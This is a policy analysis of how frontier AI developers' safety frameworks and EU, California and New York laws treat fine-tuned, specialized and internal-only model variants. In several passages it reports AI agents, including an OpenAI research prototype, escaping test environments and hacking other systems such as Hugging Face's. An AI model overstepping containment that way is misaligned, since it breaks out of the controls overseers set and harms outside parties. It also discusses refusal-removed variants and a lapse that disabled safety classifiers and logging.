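Anthropic gave a partial rationale for this kind of distinction in May 2025, when it narrowed its security standard. It argued that the weapons threat in question came from large numbers of users reaching an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal a model didn't change the risk much. This argument is reasonable for CB-1, the threshold for helping people with basic training, but less convincing for CB-2, where the danger is one well-funded team that lacks a world-leading specialist, because such a team needs access to the model only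 once.

Anthropic's current policy also has no threshold for cybersecurity. METR listed cyber operations among the threats in version 2.2 of the policy, which was in force in December 2025. Anthropic still tests its models for hacking and restricted Mythos Preview because of what it found. But a variant specialized for hacking wouldn't cross any threshold in the policy because of that skill.

The policy doesn't mention fine-tuned or specialized variants. In the closest passage, Anthropic says it expects to analyze similar models together, "with appropriate justification for any such groupings". Grouping makes sense for products such as Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Anthropic describes as two configurations of one model. It is harder to justify for a biology variant and its parent, since the extra training could have changed the variant's biology skills. Anthropic doesn't specify what would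 count as appropriate justification.

The phrase "publicly deployed" is also undefined, so it is unclear whether it covers a model that Anthropic sells only to vetted laboratories. Anthropic seems to read the phrase broadly, since it has published risk analyses of restricted models.

Anthropic's policy calls for a separate risk analysis between scheduled reports in two cases. The first is when Anthropic publicly deploys a model "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analyzed in public. The second is when it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater misalignment or research risks than those models, and it then has 30 days to publish the analysis. The policy gives no number for "significantly". The 30 days start when Anthropic makes the finding, which could be well after staff begin using the model.

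Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out and interpreting the policy, approve each report. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint some of the directors, receive the report afterwards. They have to approve it only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on comparisons with other developers.

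Anthropic must also share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, and any employee can report a suspected violation anonymously. This may be the more useful check on variants, because one of those employees might know about a fine-tune that the report omits.

Anthropic can omit trade secrets or details that would help attackers from the public version of the report, but it must note each omission. Outside review is mandatory if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it, though that review can be private. It is also mandatory if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the omissions prevent readers from judging the risk themselves.

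### What the reports say about variants and internal models

Anthropic has reported on more variants than its policy names. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) includes alignment assessments of a version of Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals and of Claude Gov, a line of models for US government customers. These assessments cover behavior, so they don't show whether either variant is more capable than the general release.

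METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report covers only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it doesn't apply to Mythos Preview. METR also judged that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected to the sample size, wording and coarse questions of a survey about how people used the model, which was part of Anthropic's evidence. In April, Anthropic published a separate risk report for Mythos Preview and rated the overall risk of harmful actions by the model "very low, but higher than for previous models".

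Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is more informative about internal models. It has sections on unreleased models and on Anthropic's review before deploying a model internally. It also describes two models, called Model 1 and Model 2. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos 5, while Model 2 is "somewhat more capable" and only for internal use.

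Anthropic tested Model 2 on CoBench, a set of 449 real problems from its own research and engineering. Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview, according to *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026) in the Chinese news outlet Yicai. Anthropic estimates that a system able to fully replace its technical staff would score at least 85%.

These are some of the few published scores that compare an internal-only model with a released one on the same test. If the results are independent, Model 2's 12.5-point lead over Mythos 5 is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many general benchmarks, Model 2 was only about 1.5 points ahead, with a wide margin of error. Mowshowitz estimates that 1.5 points is about a month of progress.

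One would expect a specialized variant to improve a lot on one kind of work and only a little overall. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic didn't give Model 2 a full set of general skills because it only needed the model for internal work. Anthropic doesn't seem to have said how it trained the model, but the scores do show that most of a lead that matters inside the company can fail to show up in a general index.

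In Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic also described Model 2 as one of "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release" and said that it trains and evaluates these versions as part of its normal research. Those evaluations could be anything from a quick coding benchmark to a full set of biology tests. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish results for versions outside the scope of its reports.

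The August report also gives a good reason not to assume internal use is safe. As 吕's article explains, an internal-only setting was accidentally applied to about 50,000 outside contractors, which turned off the classifiers that block dangerous biological information. The fault lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic's normal monitoring missed it for almost a year because the setting also turned off logging. Anthropic later found no evidence of misuse, though the missing logs would have made misuse harder to find.

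The contractors' access was a problem even without a new variant, because they could use a model with fewer safeguards than customers faced and were a much larger group than "internal" suggests. A policy that relaxes its misuse rules for internal models depends on the company knowing who can use them and with which safeguards.

Anthropic's August report, published on August 14, covers the company's models as of July 15. The next one is due between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027. Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models. A pause in releases doesn't by itself stop a company from training and using new models, so the rules for internal models matter more while it lasts.

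The Financial Times reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). If that part was the threshold for automated research, Anthropic would need outside review of any heavily redacted report on the models concerned.

### Google DeepMind's rules for new versions

Google DeepMind deals with variants more directly. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated April 17, is the latest listed on its *The Frontier Safety Framework* page. Google counts two versions as one model if most of their underlying ability comes from a single "foundational training run". A fine-tuned biology variant is therefore a version of its parent, and Google has separate rules for deciding whether a new version needs testing.

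Google's main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and machine learning research. In April 2026, Google added lower levels, called Tracked Capability Levels, for CBRN weapons and for a model's ability to evade basic oversight.

The full test is a "critical capability assessment", which Google carries out before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. When it wants to deploy a later version externally, it needs another assessment only if both of these are true:

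- the version has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance"
- Google believes the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

The two-part rule works well for a variant that has gained skill. Google can skip the full assessment after a small gain if the parent is far below a threshold, but the same gain could undermine the earlier judgment if the parent is just below one. OpenAI's footnote 6 doesn't take into account how far the parent is from a threshold.

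The rule works less well for a variant that differs only in refusing less. It has no new capabilities, so it doesn't meet the first condition, even if Google had relied on the parent's refusals to keep the risk acceptable. Google must also review the remaining risk before any external deployment of a model that has reached one of its levels, and that review should consider the weaker refusals. But if testers had placed the parent below the level because it refused their questions, neither rule would clearly require a new test.

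To find out whether a version has improved, Google runs a "material capability change assessment" on various checkpoints after a post-training run. The assessment draws on the version's origin, size, general benchmark results and the kinds of data it handles, such as text or images. Google may also run short versions of its dangerous capability tests. This quick check is probably the most useful rule for variants in any of the policies.

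The weakness of Google's approach is that it relies on general benchmarks. OpenAI says GPT-Rosalind-5.5 was about as good as its parent outside biology, so a general benchmark might have shown little change. Anthropic's Model 2 had a large lead on research problems but a small one on a general index. The short dangerous capability tests would be much more likely to detect a narrow gain, but Google only says that it "may" run them.

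Google also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its Critical Capability Levels, in case a model reaches a level before the next full assessment. Google doesn't say how large this margin is, and a variant could use it up. Google tries to test models with suitable tools, computing power and "other augmentations" to judge what people could build with them. These augmentations could include task-specific fine-tuning, but the framework doesn't mention it.

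### Exceptions and internal use at Google

Google can skip the full assessment for a "low-risk" external deployment, such as one to a small number of trusted testers. An internal body has to decide that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached one of the levels. This exception could apply to Case A, the biology variant for vetted customers, at least while it has few customers. It probably wouldn't fit a product like GPT-Rosalind, which eligible organizations anywhere can now apply to use. OpenAI's framework has no such exception.

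Google's definition of a frontier model creates another gap, because it requires a model to "display significant generality" and handle a wide range of tasks. AlphaFold 3 and AlphaGenome do little except biology, so they don't seem to qualify, even though they are among Google's most capable biology models. Google may check non-frontier models to see whether they need a full assessment, but it doesn't promise to.

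Google's rules for internal use depend on the type of danger. For misuse, Google requires safeguards "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". It considers background checks and access restrictions enough against insiders. Models that reach the capability levels for machine learning research or evading oversight also need a review before "high-risk internal deployments", which Google defines by what employees use the model for. Its examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating AI research.

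Defining risk by use improves on OpenAI's phrase "large-scale internal deployment", because a few people can do a lot of damage with a model that has access to sensitive systems. But the review applies only to a model that has reached one of the levels, and someone has to assess the model to know whether it has. For machine learning research, Google can also look at how much its own research has sped up, without testing each model separately.

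Google refers doubtful cases to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it. The framework's governance section is three sentences long. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes the update as an improvement overall but calls this section thin and notes that the framework still relies on internal judgment.

Google makes no general promise in the framework to publish test results. If a model reaches a Critical Capability Level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, Google "aims" to share relevant information with governments. Anthropic published scores for Model 2, which is internal-only, but Google doesn't seem to have published scores for any named internal-only model.

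The table compares these two policies with OpenAI's.

| Developer | What calls for a test | Fine-tuned versions | How large a change | Who decides | Are results published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public deployment, or an internal model with greater misalignment or research risks | Not named | "Significantly" more capable or risky | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, with redactions, for models in scope |
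| Google DeepMind | First external deployment | Versions of the parent model | A material gain that could undermine the earlier risk judgment | An unnamed "governance function" | No general promise |
| OpenAI | A plausible chance of reaching a threshold, with risks that existing safeguards don't address | Named in a footnote | "Unexpectedly significant" | Safety Advisory Group on scope, leadership on deployment | For "major deployments" |

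### The large research model and the small biology fine-tune

Case C is an internal research model as large as the general release but trained for different skills. Anthropic's policy covers it if staff use it for large-scale autonomous research, or if Anthropic decides that it poses significantly greater misalignment or research risks than earlier models. Anthropic did report on Model 2, a fairly close real example. If the different skills were in biology or hacking, with no added autonomy, the policy wouldn't require a report.

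An analysis required by a rule like Anthropic's could also come too late. The company would have 30 days to publish it after deciding that a model was unusually risky. OpenAI began training its research models in May and June 2026, and one of them broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, so the analysis could easily have come after the attack. Anthropic's review before internal deployment might have caught the risk earlier, but the policy itself doesn't require a test before staff start using a model.

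At Google, Case C could count as a new model or as a version of an existing one, depending on whether it shares a foundational training run with the general release. Either way, the required assessment has no deadline, because it comes before external deployment and nobody plans to release this model. Google also applies its risk process to checkpoints "as appropriate, throughout the model development process", so it may well test this one. If the model reached one of the research or oversight levels, high-risk internal use would need a review.

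Case D, the small biology fine-tune used by a dozen researchers, falls outside Anthropic's policy because Anthropic hasn't deployed it publicly and greater biology capability isn't one of the risks that bring an internal model into scope. If Anthropic later sold it, the next Risk Report would have to cover it, perhaps grouped with the model it was fine-tuned from.

Google's policy is a little more likely to cover Case D, because a few days of training on laboratory records could count as a post-training run. Google would then check the result for a material change in capability. However, Google describes these checks mainly as preparation for external deployment, and it doesn't define "post-training run". It may have meant only the major runs that produce a new product, not an experiment by one team.

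If Google did test the fine-tune and found that it had reached the CBRN level, it would have to protect the weights to what it calls Security Level 2+, which includes measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It would not need safeguards against misuse until it offered the model to outsiders. Google would still learn from the test that a dozen people were working with a model at that level, which seems well worth knowing.

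### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

In December 2025, METR compared the policies of twelve companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI (now part of SpaceX). The twelve include companies in South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, but none in China. The table shows what METR found in four of the policies.

| Developer | Risks covered | Sets when or how often to test | Aims for full elicitation | Conditions for halting development |
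|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | CBRN, cybersecurity, advanced autonomy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | CBRN, cybersecurity, automated AI research | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Malicious use, loss of control | No | No | No |

A rule for "models" could cover every fine-tuned copy or only the few that a company gives a name. The first reading would require testing hundreds of minor versions, so companies will usually prefer the second. The wording of each threshold also affects variants in ways the companies may not have intended.

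Meta sets its thresholds by how far frontier AI would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. This compares a model with everything else an attacker could use, so an internal variant could be much more dangerous than Meta's own release and still fall below the threshold if another company's model offered the same help. However, Meta says it will stop developing a model that reaches the critical threshold if it can't mitigate the risk, which could apply to a model in Case C even if Meta never planned to release it.

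Microsoft's lowest CBRN rating covers a model that "does not respond to queries related to developing and delivering CBRN attacks". A model could therefore rate Low because it refuses, and a version without refusals could rate much higher with the same knowledge. Microsoft's commitment to full elicitation should prevent this if its testers remove refusals first, but defining the rating by what the model can do would be safer.

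Under Amazon's rule, the development team adds safeguards when tests show that "an Amazon frontier model" has crossed a critical threshold. Case C is probably a frontier model because of its size. Case D might not be, since a short fine-tune of a released model doesn't obviously advance the frontier.

xAI's policy has the least to say about when to test. The company describes thresholds, metrics and procedures that it "may utilize", and METR found no commitments on the timing of tests or on full elicitation. A policy like that doesn't clearly require tests of either Case C or Case D.

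The policies of G42 and NVIDIA come closer to recognizing specialization. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, mentions biological design tools and considers it critical to develop measures for them over time. NVIDIA's risk categories depend on a model's intended use and autonomy as well as its capabilities. With an approach like NVIDIA's, turning a general model into a virology assistant could change its risk category before anyone measured a gain in its capabilities.

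### An outside grade for the policies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded the same twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

The grades measure whether a commitment exists on paper, so a company could do better or worse in practice. They don't measure how well the policies cover variants, but two of the findings apply to variants directly. One is that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has broken a commitment. Google's optional tests of new versions are an example.

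Few of the twelve companies have independent oversight. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and Anthropic's score of 75% was by far the highest. Seven companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors. Doubtful cases are common with variants, so it matters a lot whether the people who decide them are separate from the people who want to use the model.

Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. Similarly, a policy that combined Google's checks after post-training, Anthropic's reports on internal models and OpenAI's explicit coverage of internal agents would catch many more variants than any of the three companies' policies does alone. If it also required short biology and hacking tests in the checks, it could cover Case D with fairly little extra effort.

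Some of the grades are out of date. Anthropic has replaced version 2.2 with a very different policy and published five versions between February and July 2026. Anthropic might gain points for letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews, and lose points for no longer specifying which protections it will require at each future level. Google has moved from version 3.0 to 3.1, which added its lower thresholds and the short governance section.

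## What the law requires for variants and internal use

Laws in the European Union, California and New York cover a specialized variant that a company sells if its training used enough computing power. None clearly requires a dangerous capability evaluation of a variant that stays inside the company. California's law, and New York's from January 2027, make large developers publish how they handle the risks of internal use and send the state confidential summaries of any assessments they make. It is uncertain whether the EU's law applies to internal models.

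### When the EU's AI Act applies to a model nobody sells

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for models and for systems, the tools and products that companies build around models. Its main duty on dangerous capabilities, in Article 55, applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. Companies that provide these models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. Under the 2024 text, a model is presumed to belong in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

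The duty to assess a model depends on the company placing it on the EU market. Pistillo (2026) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary, that if a company plans to sell a model, the assessment has to begin during development. The Act has no clear rule for a model the company will never sell, and there are serious arguments for and against applying the duty to it.

The argument for coverage that Pistillo finds more persuasive starts from the rule that a company can put a system "into service" by supplying it for its own use in the EU. An internal coding agent for staff in Paris would qualify. Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into such a system. Most internal models would meet this condition, because a model needs tools and access to data before it is much use to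 staff.

A broader argument is that "placing on the market" already includes supplying a model for use in the company's own business. The European Commission's guidelines give this some support by listing a model "used for internal processes" as an example. But Pistillo doubts that this reading fits the natural meaning of the phrase, and the reading would remove most of the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

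Leaving out internal general-purpose models would also be odd, because the Act could then miss the strongest models while still covering internal tools built on weaker, narrower ones. METR's full report on early 2026, which Pistillo quotes, estimates that internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average.

However, the Act's scope clause mentions "putting into service" only for systems, while for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

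The best argument against coverage probably comes from another sentence in Recital 97, which Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. The duties for models "should in any case not apply" when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. This would exempt a model that sorts internal records. It would apply less clearly to a research model that writes code or training data for the next commercial release, since that work is arguably essential to a product.

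Both sides therefore rely on the same recital, which can help interpret the Act's articles but can't override them. Pistillo concludes that the Act could apply to internal use but calls the question open.

If everyone who uses the model works in San Francisco, the company hasn't supplied it for use in the EU. The Act can also apply when staff in the EU use a system, or use the output of a system that runs elsewhere. But in those cases the Act covers the system, which doesn't obviously trigger the duty to assess the model for systemic risk.

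### What the research exemptions leave out

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts models and systems that a company developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo reads this as covering far less than every model a lab's researchers use, because Recital 25 separates scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until the model goes into use.

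The Act defines neither kind of research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals law. There, scientific research means work with small quantities under controlled conditions, while product research can extend to full-scale production. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers train to deceive in order to study deception, but not a model that staff use to make training runs more efficient.

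The analogy is useful but imperfect. The Large Hadron Collider is scientific and enormous, so a project's scale can't determine whether it counts as scientific research. Purpose is not a much clearer test, because a finding from basic research may end up in the next product.

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. The exemption would normally cover a dangerous capability evaluation of a model that nobody uses yet, but not later use of the model. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

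### How the Code of Practice treats variants

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, sets out one way to comply with the Act. Developers who choose to sign it agree to assess systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle" and to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they find the risks acceptable.

They also send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. The report must describe the versions the developer sells "and/or" uses, including differences in their risks and safeguards. This is closer to a list of variants than anything in the company policies. However, the requirement applies only to models the Act covers, because a voluntary code can't extend the law.

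The Commission's guidelines treat whatever a company does to its own model after the main pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. On this reading, a biology fine-tune of a released model is a version of a model already on the market, even if the company never sells the fine-tune. EU law might then cover a small fine-tune more easily than a large research model with its own pretraining.

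A developer can rely partly on its tests of another model under the Code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer models". The conditions apply separately to each systemic risk:

- The comparison model must have been through the Code's full risk assessment with acceptable results, or have been on the market before the Code came out.
- The new model must score no higher on relevant light benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
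- The developer must know of no difference in training, abilities or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

A model that qualifies can skip independent outside evaluation. It may also qualify for lighter reporting, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, April 2026), a guide for developers and regulators. The developer still has to run the light benchmarks on the new model and can't rely on the parent's results alone. A variant with extra biology training might qualify for cybersecurity but not for biology. A refusal-free variant would have trouble meeting the last condition even if its scores hadn't changed.

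### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer later makes.

This rule works well for variants. Suppose a company trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and then uses another 10²² to fine-tune it on biology. The fine-tuning alone uses one ten-thousandth of the threshold, but the variant counts as a frontier model because its total includes the parent's training.

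The definition has other gaps. It covers only models designed for general output, which leaves out tools such as AlphaFold 3. A highly capable model could also be efficient enough to stay under the threshold, and then its lightly fine-tuned variants wouldn't be covered either. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definition.

The main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The framework must describe how the company tests models against its thresholds and how it reviews the results before deploying a model or using it "extensively internally". It must also address catastrophic risk from internal use.

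SB 53 doesn't set a minimum standard for any of this, but it requires companies to follow what they publish. The dispute over whether OpenAI broke its own policy with GPT-5.3-Codex was therefore also a legal dispute. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to these duties.

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A large developer's report must summarize the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but each company must explain in its framework how it decides. A company that defines the term narrowly could sell several specialized variants without publishing a new report.

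Under the law, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to third parties, unless the main purpose is for them to develop or evaluate it. Lending a refusal-free variant to an outside tester is therefore not deployment. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not specify whether such lending counts as deployment.

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their models. Summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets. This wording requires developers to summarize assessments but not to carry them out, so a company may have nothing to summarize for a variant that its framework doesn't call for testing.

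The public doesn't see these summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. Before the bill passed, lawmakers removed internal-use assessments from its public disclosure requirements, according to a California Legislature analysis. They also lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million.

The quarterly schedule is slow compared with the pace of development. Delaney and colleagues point out that Anthropic was using an early version of Mythos Preview internally from February 24, 2026, six weeks before announcing it. A six-week period could fall entirely between two quarterly summaries.

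### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original text with language close to SB 53's and set an effective date of January 1, 2027.

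The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), the codified version, has almost word for word the same definitions. It sets the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, counts later fine-tuning in the same way and defines "deploy" identically. A "substantially modified" model requires the same kind of public report, and the company again defines that term in its framework.

New York is somewhat stricter about internal use. A company that wants to send its summaries less often than every three months needs the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services. That office can share the summaries with other government bodies and write rules that require more reporting or publication. It could use this power to ask for a list of internal variants, though the Act doesn't require it to.

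The Act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. Large developers must keep a current disclosure statement on file, even for a model with no customers. The statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts, so officials won't learn from it which models exist. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that on November 17 the state announced a team dedicated to enforcing the act, and that it has opened registration. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states by the think tank American Enterprise Institute (AEI).

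The table compares what each law requires of a large developer.

| Law | What the developer must assess | What officials receive | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code | Systemic risks of covered models throughout their lifecycle | A Model Report, including versions in use | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce the risks |
| SB 53 | Whatever the developer's own framework commits it to | Summaries of any internal-use assessments, and reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days | The framework, and a report on each new or substantially modified model it deploys |
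| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same as under SB 53 | The same summaries, and incident reports within 72 hours | The same as under SB 53 |

Both state laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. Most categories involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would qualify only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls and had materially increased catastrophic risk.

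### Guidance on internal-use reports

Because the state laws leave so much to companies, Delaney and colleagues propose a common standard for reports on internal use. The reports would cover any internal system that poses more risk than everything the developer has released. A system could qualify because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards or had unusual training that makes its behavior harder to predict. Their examples include helpful-only models and existing models that further reinforcement learning has made much better at acting independently.

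Each report would cover two dangers, a model misbehaving and an employee misusing or stealing a model. For both, the company would examine means, motive and opportunity. An employee's means depend partly on how much the internal model can help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks compared with public models. Examining this help would fill the gap in Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies on weapons tests for internal models.

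If a change significantly undermined a company's earlier safety argument, the company would have 14 days to send a new one. Quarterly reports would capture the combined effect of many small changes. When several similar models are in use, the company could report on the riskiest one and explain why its reasoning also applies to the others.

Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals go beyond the legal minimum in several respects. They also say the laws require internal-use risk reports, which is a little stronger than SB 53's wording about "any assessment". The proposal is sensible, but the rest of the process can't begin until someone notices that a variant is riskier than the released models.

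### How the laws apply to three test cases

The law is clearest for **Case A**, the biology variant for vetted customers. Vetted customers are third parties, so selling to them counts as deployment in California and New York. Selling to customers in the EU also places the model on the market there. The AI Act would require the developer to assess the variant if it has systemic risk. Whether state law requires a transparency report would depend on the variant's training compute and on whether it is new or substantially modified.

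OpenAI's system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 could serve as this report, since SB 53 accepts system cards. The first GPT-Rosalind also came out after SB 53 took effect, but its launch post mentions no system card. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke the law, because it might have published the information elsewhere, judged the modification too small to require a report, or trained the model below the threshold. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is correct.

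**Case C**, the large internal research model, can be a frontier model under both state laws even if it is never released. If its training exceeded the threshold, the company must address the model's risks in its framework and send the state summaries of any assessments of its internal use. The company does not have to publish a transparency report because the model has no customers. A prototype that only a few people use might not count as "extensively" used.

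In the EU, the requirements for Case C depend on whether the law covers internal use at all. The scientific research exemption seems unlikely to apply if the model helps build products. The exemption for work before a model goes into service is more likely to apply while staff are still training and testing the model than once they use it as a regular tool.

**Case D** is the small biology fine-tune that a dozen researchers use. Its parent's training compute counts toward its own, so it can easily qualify as a frontier model in California and New York. But it has no customers and is hardly in extensive use, so the developer mainly has to follow its own framework's provisions on internal risks. The state laws make the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind enforceable, but they don't fill the gap those frameworks leave for a model like this.

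EU law might require more in Case D if the parent model is already on the EU market, because the fine-tune could count as part of the parent's lifecycle. The developer would then have to consider whether the new training had changed the biological risk. This argument fails if the parent isn't on the market or the fine-tune falls under a research exemption.

### Enforcement in Europe

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026).

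The law's first public test may concern internal models. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), the Commission had asked both companies by mid-October how they contain and test their models. Both had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

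Some lawyers argue that the research exemption excludes such testing from the Act. This argument is fairly strong for OpenAI's research prototype, which the company never intended to sell. It is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the same July incident and was already available to customers, because Article 2(8) covers only testing before a model reaches the market or goes into service. The Commission could also argue that the exemption ended when the agents began acting on real systems, although the drafters probably meant planned field trials when they excluded real-world testing from the exemption. A decision on either point would make the law on internal models much clearer to developers.

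### The White House accord

The United States has no comparable federal requirement, but Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31.

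These commitments could affect internal models, since an auditor might examine how a company controls them. But the reported terms don't require companies to test internal-only or specialized variants, or to publish results for them. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and could still add such a requirement.

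## Whether a test of the release can stand in for its variants

No law or company policy clearly requires developers to test every variant, so they will often apply the parent model's result to a variant they haven't tested. This is reasonable if the parent scored far below the threshold and the extra training was unlikely to add much capability, but it isn't safe if the parent was close to the threshold. Developers rarely know how much capability the training added until they test the variant.

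### The case for relying on the parent

OpenAI sometimes openly uses a release's test results to judge a variant. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls GPT-5.5's safety results "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same underlying model with more computing power per question. OpenAI tested Pro separately only where it thought the extra computing power could materially change the risk.

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is a harder case because its weights differ from its parent's. OpenAI ran new biology tests on it, but the system card also contains the four usual reasons for relying on a parent's results: little had changed in training, the extra data was unrelated to one of the risks, the users were vetted, and OpenAI already treated the parent as dangerous. OpenAI gave no results for Rosalind's general abilities outside biology because it considered them comparable to GPT-5.5's.

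The argument that a variant needs no separate test because little changed is most convincing when its weights are identical to the release's. But GPT-5.5 Pro has the same weights as GPT-5.5 and still scored 5.5 points higher on TroubleshootingBench. When the weights differ, the amount of training is a poor guide to its effect. Removing refusals takes little training compared with building a model, but it was the main reason gpt-oss's score on one biology test rose from zero to above the human experts' score.

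The claim that Rosalind's training data is unrelated to AI self-improvement is credible, but similar claims can be wrong for other models or risks. Training on harmless chemistry data has improved open models' performance on chemical-weapons tasks, and OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.2-Codex refused far fewer biology questions than its general counterpart.

Limiting a model to a few vetted users makes misuse less likely, which is a reason to accept more risk from a capable model, but it doesn't change what the model can do. It also offers little protection if someone steals the weights or if the model causes harm by itself. For example, only a small number of OpenAI staff used the research prototype that broke into Hugging Face.

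If the developer already treats the parent as dangerous, a similar rating for the variant may change nothing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the flagship Sol and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, High in both biology and cybersecurity. Sharing a rating is usually cautious, but it doesn't show how close a variant is to Critical, and it doesn't help in AI self-improvement, where all three models were below High. It also fails if the variant has lost the refusals that made the parent's risk acceptable.

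### When the inference is safe

Let *s* be the release's score on a test of a dangerous skill, *g* the most a variant could add to that score, and *T* the score at which the developer would treat a model as dangerous. The release's result covers the variant only if *s* + *g* is below *T*.

The numbers in this table are invented. The threshold is 80 and the possible gain is 10 points in every row.

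| Release's score (*s*) | Highest score for a variant (*s* + *g*) | Does the release's result cover the variant? |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | Yes, with 30 points to spare |
| 65 | 75 | Yes, with 5 points to spare |
| 72 | 82 | No |

The same gain changes the outcome in the last row but not in the first. In these terms, OpenAI's footnote 6 covers *g* but not the distance from *s* to *T*.

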